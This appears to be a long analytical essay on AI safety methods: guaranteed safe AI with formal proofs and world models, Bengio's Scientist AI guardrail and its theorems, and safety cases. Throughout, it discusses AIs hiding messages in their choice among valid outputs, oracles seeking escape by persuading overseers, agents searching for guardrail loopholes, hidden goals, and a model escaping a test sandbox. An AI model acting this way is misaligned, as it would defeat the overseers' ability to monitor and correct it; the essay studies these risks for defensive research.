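An output that passes verification could still contain something unwanted. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits of information, perhaps as a hidden message to another AI. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), written by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, recommends also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then either give the one correct answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. If this is too strict, the verifier can limit the number of acceptable answers instead.

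Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that proof is the *only* path on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But the theorem implies only that the system fails in some world that fits the axioms, which need not be the actual world. If an engineer leaves the gauge's accuracy out of the tank model, nobody can prove from that model that the tank is safe, even if the real gauge is excellent. The lack of a proof is a good reason for caution about a system that faces a capable adversary, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe, or that anyone can write axioms good enough to prove it safe.

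### How much of the risk a proof removes

Ammann says the two most substantive critiques she has seen are a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic. Dickson's central objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world.

He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used formal verification to show that the landing computer's design was free of internal errors for every permitted input. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, removing every software error would cut the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

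Dickson also claims that proponents expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to the 2024 proposal, in which the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. He is right about that proposal, but Dickson's description better fits the earlier one by Tegmark and Omohundro, who offer proof to people who want to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

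Quantifying the risk is a more reasonable aim, but it makes the world model more important. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something dangerous, even a perfect proof won't reduce that chance.

### DNA machines

Both sides have used machines that make DNA to order as a test case. Someone could use such a machine to build a dangerous virus. The 2024 proposal includes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

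Dickson thinks this is far beyond current science. He says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if all of them were that simple and did not interact, simulating a body for one year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much computation.

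The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. In 2024 scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

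Ammann answers that a safety proof does not need so much detail. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. Each comparison would involve a patch of cell membrane only about 200 nanometres across. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a person, whatever happens in the rest of the body. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but an overapproximation can produce false alarms and still be sound.

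This improves on simulating a whole body, and it shows how a well-chosen specification can make a proof much easier. But it covers only one kind of danger. A sequence might encode a toxin, harm crops, or do damage after someone inserts it directly into human cells (one of Dickson's own examples). Ammann acknowledges that her plan is too hard for current capabilities, and comparing the proteins would need a model that nobody has shown to be sound.

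Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. He says a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This specification is much more practical, since a computer only has to compare two strings of letters. But it leaves the difficult judgement about harm to the board, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence. Omohundro also says that he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which describes AI that would not synthesise biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

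### Physics, bridges and adversaries

Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's points but not his conclusion. He argues that engineers can design new systems so that verification is possible, and don't need to verify every system that exists. He has also defended this view with Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 proposal. He gives the same answer to people who cite results such as Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave.

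He argues that physics is already good enough, because the known laws predict the result of every experiment under everyday conditions and engineers have reliable approximations for fluids, solids and electronics. Critics reply that nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from those laws. Even for freezing water, scientists use experiments on real ice to help choose their approximations.

Omohundro points out that one can often prove a limit without predicting events in detail. A weight of mass m moving at speed v on an ideal spring of stiffness k, stretched by a distance x, has constant energy E = ½mv² + ½kx². Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, one can prove that the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point without calculating its path. Engineers use similar arguments for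 much more complicated machines. Nobody has found a comparable quantity that limits what a human mind or a society might do.

Omohundro also uses the example of bridges, which engineers build by precise rules and which often stand for centuries. An AI could translate the rules into a formal language and prove that a new design follows them, so that anyone could check the design without trusting the engineer. But the rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails in a way the rules don't cover. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants engineers to prove safety against every attack that a specified class of adversaries could make.

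Specifying that class is difficult even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, because that requirement concerns only the program. To prove that the program never harms another computer on the internet, the programmer would need a description of all the software the program might reach, including its undiscovered errors, since a series of ordinary, permitted requests might trigger one.

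A proof may also fail to describe the machine it is meant to cover. If a DNA machine comes with a proof of safety, Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the machine on the table matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot even inspect the computer it runs on. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that stored bits flip in neighbouring rows.

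Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this and propose hardware with its own proofs, starting with simple sensors and chips. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases the secret keys it needs to work. This would make attacks harder, but safety would then depend on whether the model of the sensors includes every physical attack, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open research problem. Dickson expects people would have to keep inspecting the machines and doubts leading AI companies would allow it.

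### Monitors and shorter guarantees

Ammann proposes two further ways to cope with an imperfect world model. The first is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the tank's pressure ever rises by more than 0.5 bar in a second, the model is wrong, and the monitor switches control to a more cautious backup.

The second is to guarantee safety only for a short time. An unverified advanced controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still rescue it. Before each step, the gatekeeper checks whether two more steps under the advanced controller might put the system in a state the backup couldn't rescue it from. If so, the backup takes over, so the verifier never has to predict what the advanced controller will do far ahead.

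Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says an actual guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", and a researcher who works on these methods also calls the name a misnomer if proof is only one of several layers of protection. The objection is less persuasive against the method itself, because the proof applies only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

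Both ideas depend on having a safe state to return to. An operator can turn off a pump, but a self-driving car needs a careful procedure for stopping in traffic. If an AI has already published instructions for making a weapon, or persuaded someone to copy the AI to another computer, no backup controller can undo that. Harm of this kind may also begin while every measurement still matches the model's predictions.

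### The retreat to narrower tasks

Ammann does not claim that guaranteed safe AI solves the whole problem. She thinks it suits domains that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. She does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She intends it for AI systems that are already too dangerous for people to deal with directly but can't discover new physical principles by pure computation.

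Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that near-future general AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. He also finds it laughable to claim that anyone could produce sound models and verify nontrivial safety properties. A model can always be made sound by widening its ranges. If the model allows the tank's pump to add anything from 0 to 20 bar a second, it surely includes the true rate, but the only controller that passes verification is one that never runs the pump.

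Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would make a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since the systems she has in mind might be able to exploit it. The critic also asked what share of valuable work such AI could do if it were used only for tasks where verification works. This is the most important question about the narrower proposal, and there is no good estimate. Ammann replies to the general worry by saying that developers could use the same tools to build many narrow applications, which together might cover a wide range of tasks. They would still leave out most of what people currently use language models for, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to release general systems without proofs.

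The narrower proposal could still reduce the harm a dangerous AI can do. If verified software protected power stations, laboratories and the data centres that run AI, a system that escaped its developer's control would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Critics point out that it could still act outside the protected infrastructure, perhaps by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro calls this problem "potentially huge". The designs he believes would be permanently safe require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure. He expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

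### What people have verified so far

Formal verification works best on small systems with exact requirements. Chip designers routinely use it on parts of a processor. In 2023 engineers reported a proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly. They split the problem into manageable pieces, and a computer then took seven and a half hours to complete the proof. For whole chips, designers still depend heavily on simulation and random tests. The best-known verified program, the operating system core seL4, has under 10,000 lines of code, and its original proof took about 20 person-years.

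AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a Meta system that proved 82.6% of a collection of theorems in 2022, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. Ammann reports that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of problems mostly from school mathematics competitions, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. Proving a large program correct is a different task from proving mathematical theorems, but the premise that AI can find proofs now looks much more plausible than the premises about world models and specifications. Dickson likewise accepts that AI will help to find proofs but thinks that modelling the world is harder, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on it.

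Even if proofs were easy to produce, verifying a large neural network directly would still be impractical. One method calculates the range of values that each artificial neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x is between 1.8 and 2.2 and 3y is between 1.2 and 1.8, so the neuron's output is between 0 and 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

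However, the ranges become too wide as the calculation moves through the network. If one neuron computes x − x, the answer is always zero, but a method that keeps only the range of each term puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. If such errors doubled the width at every layer, 50 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. More sophisticated methods track how the values are related, but they take more computation. Researchers have used them to prove, for example, that small changes to a particular picture cannot change the label an image classifier gives it. Such proofs are useful against some attacks, but they are far from a proof that an AI agent will not harm anyone. Omohundro himself doubts that these methods are practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, so he favours checking the transformers' outputs instead.

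Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, has made the largest public investment in the full approach. It set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed around world models, specifications and an AI gatekeeper. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it lost him a bet. A defender agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but replied that the criticism was unfair so soon after the proposals appeared and that the projects the agency was funding should serve as tests.

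Interest in verified software may grow as AI gets better at finding security flaws. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A program proven to have no flaws of a certain kind would be safe from attacks that rely on them, however capable the attacker. But the most urgent research the consensus lists for cyber attacks is more conventional, and includes harder tests of what AI can do, faster repairs and better monitoring. For AI agents, it lists measures such as confining them to controlled environments and intervening while they run. Neither list mentions proofs of safety, although Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all sit on the steering committee. This suggests that even some of the best-known supporters of such proofs do not expect them to secure the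 systems that companies are deploying now, though it leaves open what proof might eventually achieve.

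## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

The proofs in the previous section need a formula for harm and a world model that somebody has checked. Bengio wants to do without either. In his design, called Scientist AI, a neural network learns from data how probable various descriptions of the world are. A guardrail uses the same network to estimate how likely a proposed answer or action is to cause harm. People describe the harm in ordinary language, and if the description is ambiguous, the network assigns a probability to each possible reading.

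This can go wrong because the network is not honest, or because even an honest network may be uncertain about which description of the world is right. Bengio and his co-authors worked on uncertainty in 2024 and on honesty in 2026.

### The most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the member with the right theory may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate.

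Some theories fit the data better than others, so a guardrail has to take their posterior probabilities into account. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at 0.0001, while theory B has a posterior of 0.1 and puts it at 0.3. The weighted average is about 0.03, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.05 would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the more alarming estimate, 0.3, would block it. If B is true, the average understates the danger by a factor of ten.

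The guardrail can't use every conceivable theory, because for any action, some theory will predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. In the example, B has a posterior of 0.1 out of a combined 1.0, so it stays on the list if α is 0.05. If α is 0.2, B drops out and the estimate of harm falls to 0.0001.

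Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. By their theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate on the list is never below the true probability of harm. This guarantee covers every action at every time, so δ does not grow as the system takes more actions.

The proof uses one divided by the true theory's posterior. If the data come from the true theory, this number does not rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. That price has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling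 below δ times its prior. As long as it doesn't, the true theory stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem limits how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but the risks the guardrail permits still add up over many actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

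Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for observations drawn independently from an unchanging source. In this case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. In the example, the products are 0.00009 for A and 0.03 for B, so it uses B. With enough data, the chosen theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true value. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because its actions affect what it observes next.

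### Realizability

Both results assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those the system considers and has a prior above zero. Suppose the action would release a poisonous gas that neither A nor B accounts for, and the true chance of harm is 0.8. The cautious guardrail still outputs 0.3. With more data, the posterior tends to concentrate on the theories closest to the truth overall, but a theory can predict nearly everything well and still miss a rare harm.

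Critics object that this assumption restates the problem, because anyone who could be sure that the system's theories included the truth about every hazard would have little left to prove. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond by including every theory that people can express in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. They think this set is general enough to include a correct theory, since a computer could in principle run every known scientific model.

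This makes it much more plausible that the true theory is in the set, but its prior may be tiny. The intended prior favours short theories exponentially. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory of 1,000 bits, equivalent to about 125 characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ at 1%, the 2024 theorem would then require α to be below 10⁻³⁰³. A list with that cut-off would include almost every theory that the data had not completely ruled out, and one of them would probably predict harm from whatever the agent proposed.

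Data can make up for a small prior. A thousand independent observations, each twice as likely under the true theory as under a rival, cancel a prior disadvantage of 1,000 bits. But past data can't distinguish between two theories that agree about everything observed so far and disagree about what a new kind of AI would do.

Bengio and colleagues described one such pair in 2024. The variable called "harm" is true in one theory when harm occurs, and in the other when the system's sensors record harm. The theories make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors, so until then nobody can tell from the data which one the developers meant. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay on the list. If the first one also treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even though its data contain no examples of tampering. This is an advantage of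 using the most alarming theory instead of the most probable one.

### Exploding slot machines

The 2024 paper includes a small experiment with a simulated slot machine that has ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of listed features it has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent prefers arms with high rewards, which makes an explosion more likely. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The true list is among them, so realizability holds by construction.

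The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with each guardrail. When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

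α would have to be below about 0.00005, a very cautious setting, to guarantee with 95% probability that the guardrail never underestimated the harm. So in this experiment, the setting with a strong guarantee was safe mainly because it kept the agent from acting. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They also point out that a practical guardrail would use a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and that an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

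### Marking claims as claims

A network that misreports its own estimates would be worse than one that makes mistakes. Researchers have long worried about this in connection with oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models an oracle whose goal is to escape. Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, perhaps by persuading the people in charge to give it more control. One of the paper's remedies is to let the oracle choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe, which would restrict both its influence on people and the information it could give them.

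Bengio would rather train an oracle that has no goal of escaping. He told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had assumed an oracle must learn to predict through reinforcement learning. An oracle that learned that way to maximise its future accuracy might lie to get more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict. He compares the predictor he wants to a climate model, which gives the same forecast even if people will use it foolishly.

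Before training, Bengio and colleagues use software to mark each record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. A communication act records what a named source said, where, and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true record that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025.

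The predictor learns to explain such records. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a statement, such as the beliefs of the person who made it. The Explainer must always include whether the statement is true, and the predictor must assign that a probability. An ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write, whereas Scientist AI is meant to distinguish what a doctor would say about a drug from whether the drug works.

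Verified facts are common in mathematics and rare in psychology or politics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that verified statements are useful mainly because they teach the network how to express a fact. People can then use the same form to ask about subjects where almost all the data are things people have said.

The form may not keep its meaning when the network applies it to a new subject. The network might learn to treat "this drug is safe" as a question about what most doctors would say. Bengio and colleagues argue that this reading would explain the data less efficiently, since one fact about a drug can account for what many people say about it. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor answers consistently when researchers rephrase or translate a question. If the method fails on a subject, Bengio expects the network to become unsure, which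 would be fairly harmless in a guardrail that blocks requests it is unsure about. A confident misreading would be worse, because the guardrail would be estimating what people believe about harm instead of the harm itself.

### No reward for consequences

The predictor is trained to match the posterior, given a fixed dataset. The loss, a measure of its error, is zero only if its answer to every question equals the posterior probability, and is positive otherwise. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on what anyone will do with the answer. Nobody can compute it exactly for a problem this large, so training can only approach it.

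Consequence invariance is meant to stop training from selecting a predictor for the later effects of its predictions. Developers may train it to answer questions about the future, including what would happen if people acted on its answers. But they must not release ten versions, wait to see whose forecasts come true, and keep the most accurate one, because that would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. They can still record what happened and include it in the dataset for a later training run.

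Forecasts that influence events need special treatment. Suppose voters trust an AI so much that whichever of two candidates it predicts will win does win. Either forecast would then be accurate, and an AI with political preferences could choose between them without saying anything false. In Bengio's design, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each forecast. Ordinary computer code around the predictor, called a scaffold, then chooses among the forecasts that would still be accurate once published. It follows explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest probability of harm.

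Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if swapping two sets of possible futures leaves the past and the prior unchanged, it must also leave the course of training unchanged. Their example is a point that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecast affects the chance of each step. A predictor that steered the point toward +5 would push it right at both −3 and +3. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this, because if it pushes right at +3, it must push equally hard to the left at −3.

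The same predictor could still push the point towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition therefore does not protect against some goals, and many important events may have no mirror image that the prior treats as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided mistakes.

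### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the odds by more than a set factor. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the odds about a thousandfold.

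The same predictor provides both the answers and the guardrail, so a dishonest predictor could approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through its own guardrail, would together raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a second threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, so a dangerous predictor is one that the ideal honest reasoner would regard as dangerous.

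Theorem 5.26, their main result, concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. They sort all possible predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training,

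P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is short. Training may move the predictor from one band to another, but if the dangerous share is at most one in a billion in every band, the overall chance can't be higher.

The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly. Their argument about C relies on consequence invariance. Training rewards predictors for matching the posterior, not for causing harm, so it would favour dangerous predictors within a band only if something visible to the training procedure happened to reveal which ones were dangerous.

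R is harder to establish than Bengio's explanation on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested. He said the design protects people against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. But nearly all random networks are useless predictors with a high loss. The theorem also requires dangerous predictors to be rare in the low-loss bands, where training is supposed to end. Only the extremely few random networks that happen to be excellent predictors fall in those bands. Even if only one random network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were dangerous, half of those excellent predictors could be. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need the stronger claim about the low-loss bands.

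### A hundred errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous predictors are rare in every band because a difficult harmful plan requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates harm on all of 100 questions, and the chance of this error is one in ten on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 100 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. With a 1% chance of error per turn, and again assuming independence, the probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

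Suppose that one predictor in 1,000 has an internal feature that lowers its estimate of harm on all 100 questions. The chance that all 100 answers are wrong is then at least one in 1,000, and adding more questions to the plan would not lower that minimum. This is a common-cause failure, like a flood that disables both of a reactor's generators.

Neural networks are prone to errors with a shared cause because they use the same weights to answer every question. The argument that the predictor will be accurate depends on this sharing, since the network has to apply what it learns from mathematics to medicine and politics. A hidden goal would also be a shared cause, because it would make many separate errors serve the same end. Multiplying the probabilities of separate errors assumes that they are independent, so it is least reliable for a hidden goal, the failure people fear most.

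Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence and that the chatbot figure is only illustrative. R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors. This is correct, but R is still unknown.

A better reply is that training must include a meaningful proportion of questions about safety, so a feature that lowered every estimate of harm would noticeably increase the loss, and further training would tend to correct it. This should work against crude biases, but less well against a feature that is active only in rare circumstances. If safety questions made up 1% of the training and the feature affected one in a million of them, it would change the answer to only one training question in 100 million.

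Appendix B of the paper replaces the multiplication with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, roughly one for each question. Suppose the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and errors in m of the dimensions matter for the harm. The share of the arrow's squared length in those m dimensions then averages m/d. If d is 10,000 and m is 100, the share averages 1%, and the chance that it reaches 10% is below 10⁻³¹³.

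That tiny number depends on the predictor being able to err in 10,000 independent ways. If d is 100 and m is 1, the average is still 1%, but the same formula gives a much weaker bound of about one in 1,400. Features that affect many answers at once reduce the number of independent ways to err, even if the number of questions is extremely large.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the appendix, writing that the exponent behind the tiny probabilities "can collapse" if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss. They then assume the exponent is large enough to outweigh three other terms, which account for the number of harmful patterns, the bias in the starting weights, and whatever training reveals about which predictors are dangerous. They suggest testing the last of these by checking whether quantities visible during training can identify the dangerous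 predictors among those with similar losses.

The appendix therefore specifies what would defeat the argument but does not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues call the claim that R is small a conjecture, and say nobody has formally established it for a specific scenario. Researchers could refute it by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't rely on the assumption about C. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, and the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then the trained predictor becomes safe in the limit. This avoids counting dangerous predictors, but real training stops before the limit. The posterior also may not be safe behind the guardrail, because small permitted risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the increases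 compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold.

### Hidden goals

Even if training never rewards a goal, one might arise inside the network. A predictor that can forecast what a scheming person will do must be able to work out good schemes, and critics worry that the network could start using that ability to pursue a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal is dangerous only if it changes the predictor's answers. If it does, the answers depart from the posterior, and their argument about coordinated errors applies. This reply is a reasonable way to cover every kind of hidden goal at once, but it makes the argument depend even more on R.

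The design has two further defences. First, the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't save a plan for later. This makes long schemes harder, although the predictor uses the same weights for every question, and these could bias its answers towards the same outcome each time. Second, the Explainer has to state its reasoning in natural language, and the predictor checks each step. Training would penalise a plausible explanation that did not support its conclusion, because it would violate the rules of probability.

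These explanations cover only what the system can put into words, so the network could still hold beliefs that never appear in them. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally believes.

### What an honest predictor can miss

The theorem measures safety relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. The 2026 guardrail uses the averaged probability, 0.03 in the example of theories A and B, rather than the probability under the most alarming plausible theory. If B were true, 0.03 would be too low, but a predictor that reported it would still match its target perfectly, so the underestimate would not count as an error under the theorem. The developers could compensate with a stricter threshold, but they would need some idea of how far the average might be from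 the truth.

If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is poisonous, an honest predictor may give it a low probability of harm, and the guardrail will let it through. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, and they treat whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards as a separate question. That question may be the most important one for a technology as new as superintelligence, because the worst hazards could be ones that nobody has described.

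Besides misuse, they leave out attacks in which someone deliberately chooses the training data to make the posterior harmful. The data-marking software is so far only a list of requirements. The guardrail also works only if withholding an answer is safe, which it would not be if, say, a hospital relied on the system in an emergency.

Someone also has to specify which harm the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description an AI could not exploit would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They believe an imperfect description is enough because training never rewards the predictor for getting around it. This is an advantage over a system trained to maximise a score, but it applies only to the predictor. An agent that proposes actions to the guardrail may have a strong incentive to look for gaps in the description.

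### From predictor to agent

Bengio's public claims go further than the paper on this point. In the May interview, he told 80,000 Hours that either the predictor or "the agentic version" would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. In their paper, dated 14 July, Bengio and colleagues prove no such theorem for agents and leave their safety to future work. Bengio said in May that he had been working on agents more recently, so he may have an unpublished argument that outsiders can't check.

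The interview and the paper also differ on a smaller point, the role of random noise. Bengio said in the interview that properties of the training, such as adding noise, would help secure the guarantees. In the paper, he and his colleagues say only that noise may reduce C, and that its effect needs theoretical and empirical study. He did tell listeners to examine the conditions for themselves, and he said the research was worth trying even without a guarantee of success. His phrase "vanishingly small" fairly describes the paper's result if R is tiny, but the paper does not establish that R is tiny.

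A scaffold could easily turn the predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then taking the best one. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, recalled that critics had objected to the plan because a harmless predictor could so easily become an agent. Bengio accepts that people will want agents. He would put an agent's goals in code that people can inspect and have the predictor check every action.

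The guardrail is vulnerable because an agent searches for actions that pass the check. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, an agent that tries ten million different harmful actions will find about ten that get through. Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because there will always be some way around an imperfect guardrail.

His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network. The guardrail would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the agent away from actions for which that estimate was low. This would remove much of the incentive to search for loopholes. But it works only if the network can identify where it is likely to be wrong. Because the agent and the guardrail share a network, a single fault could also affect both the agent's choice and the guardrail's assessment of it.

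Bengio first wants to use the predictor as a guardrail around the agents that companies already build, where joint training also isn't possible. Companies train these agents separately, often by reinforcement learning, so an agent could learn to get past the guardrail. Bengio claims only that adding the predictor to existing monitors would reduce the risk somewhat and allow time to develop the safer agent. That more modest claim is easier to believe, because a monitor trained differently may catch things the existing ones miss.

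### The planned experiments

The 2026 paper is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues leave testing its main assumptions to later work. In May, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run. In one, researchers would train a model with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch by the new method and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and the marked data, and see whether deception declined as training went on. The second approach would produce a more capable system sooner, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

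The researchers also want to show that the new training doesn't make models less capable, but this has already proved difficult. Bengio said most of the openly available models they had tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. He suspects that the developers fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. A fall in scores would therefore not show that the new method had damaged a model's real abilities.

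Good test results would be evidence that the predictor is honest about the kinds of questions tested. They would reveal much less about how often training produces a dangerous predictor, because each complete training run counts as only one trial. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors independently and could tell for certain that none was dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of producing a dangerous one was below about 0.3%. Support for a chance close to "vanishingly small" would have to come from the argument about R.

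## Safety cases and layered safeguards for current systems

Anthropic released two sets of frontier models in September 2026, and nobody has a mathematical proof that either is safe. Developers instead use safety cases to argue that such models carry little risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. "Safe enough" there means the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody first has to decide how much risk to accept.

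### A short case written out

Suppose a company wants to find out how well a new model can break into computers. It plans to run the model against dummy targets on machines that have no internet connection. A short safety case for the test might read:

- Claim: the test will not harm any computer outside the test environment.
- Argument: to harm an outside computer, the model has to get out of the environment and then keep going until it has done damage. It is unlikely to get out, because the environment has no connection to the internet. If it does, a monitor will probably notice, and staff can stop the test within minutes.
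- Evidence: engineers inspected the network settings last week. Professional hackers spent two weeks trying to get out and failed. In 100 staged escapes, the monitor raised the alarm 95 times.
- Assumptions: nobody has changed the settings since the inspection. The model is no better at escaping than the hackers. A real escape would look enough like the staged ones for the monitor to recognise it.

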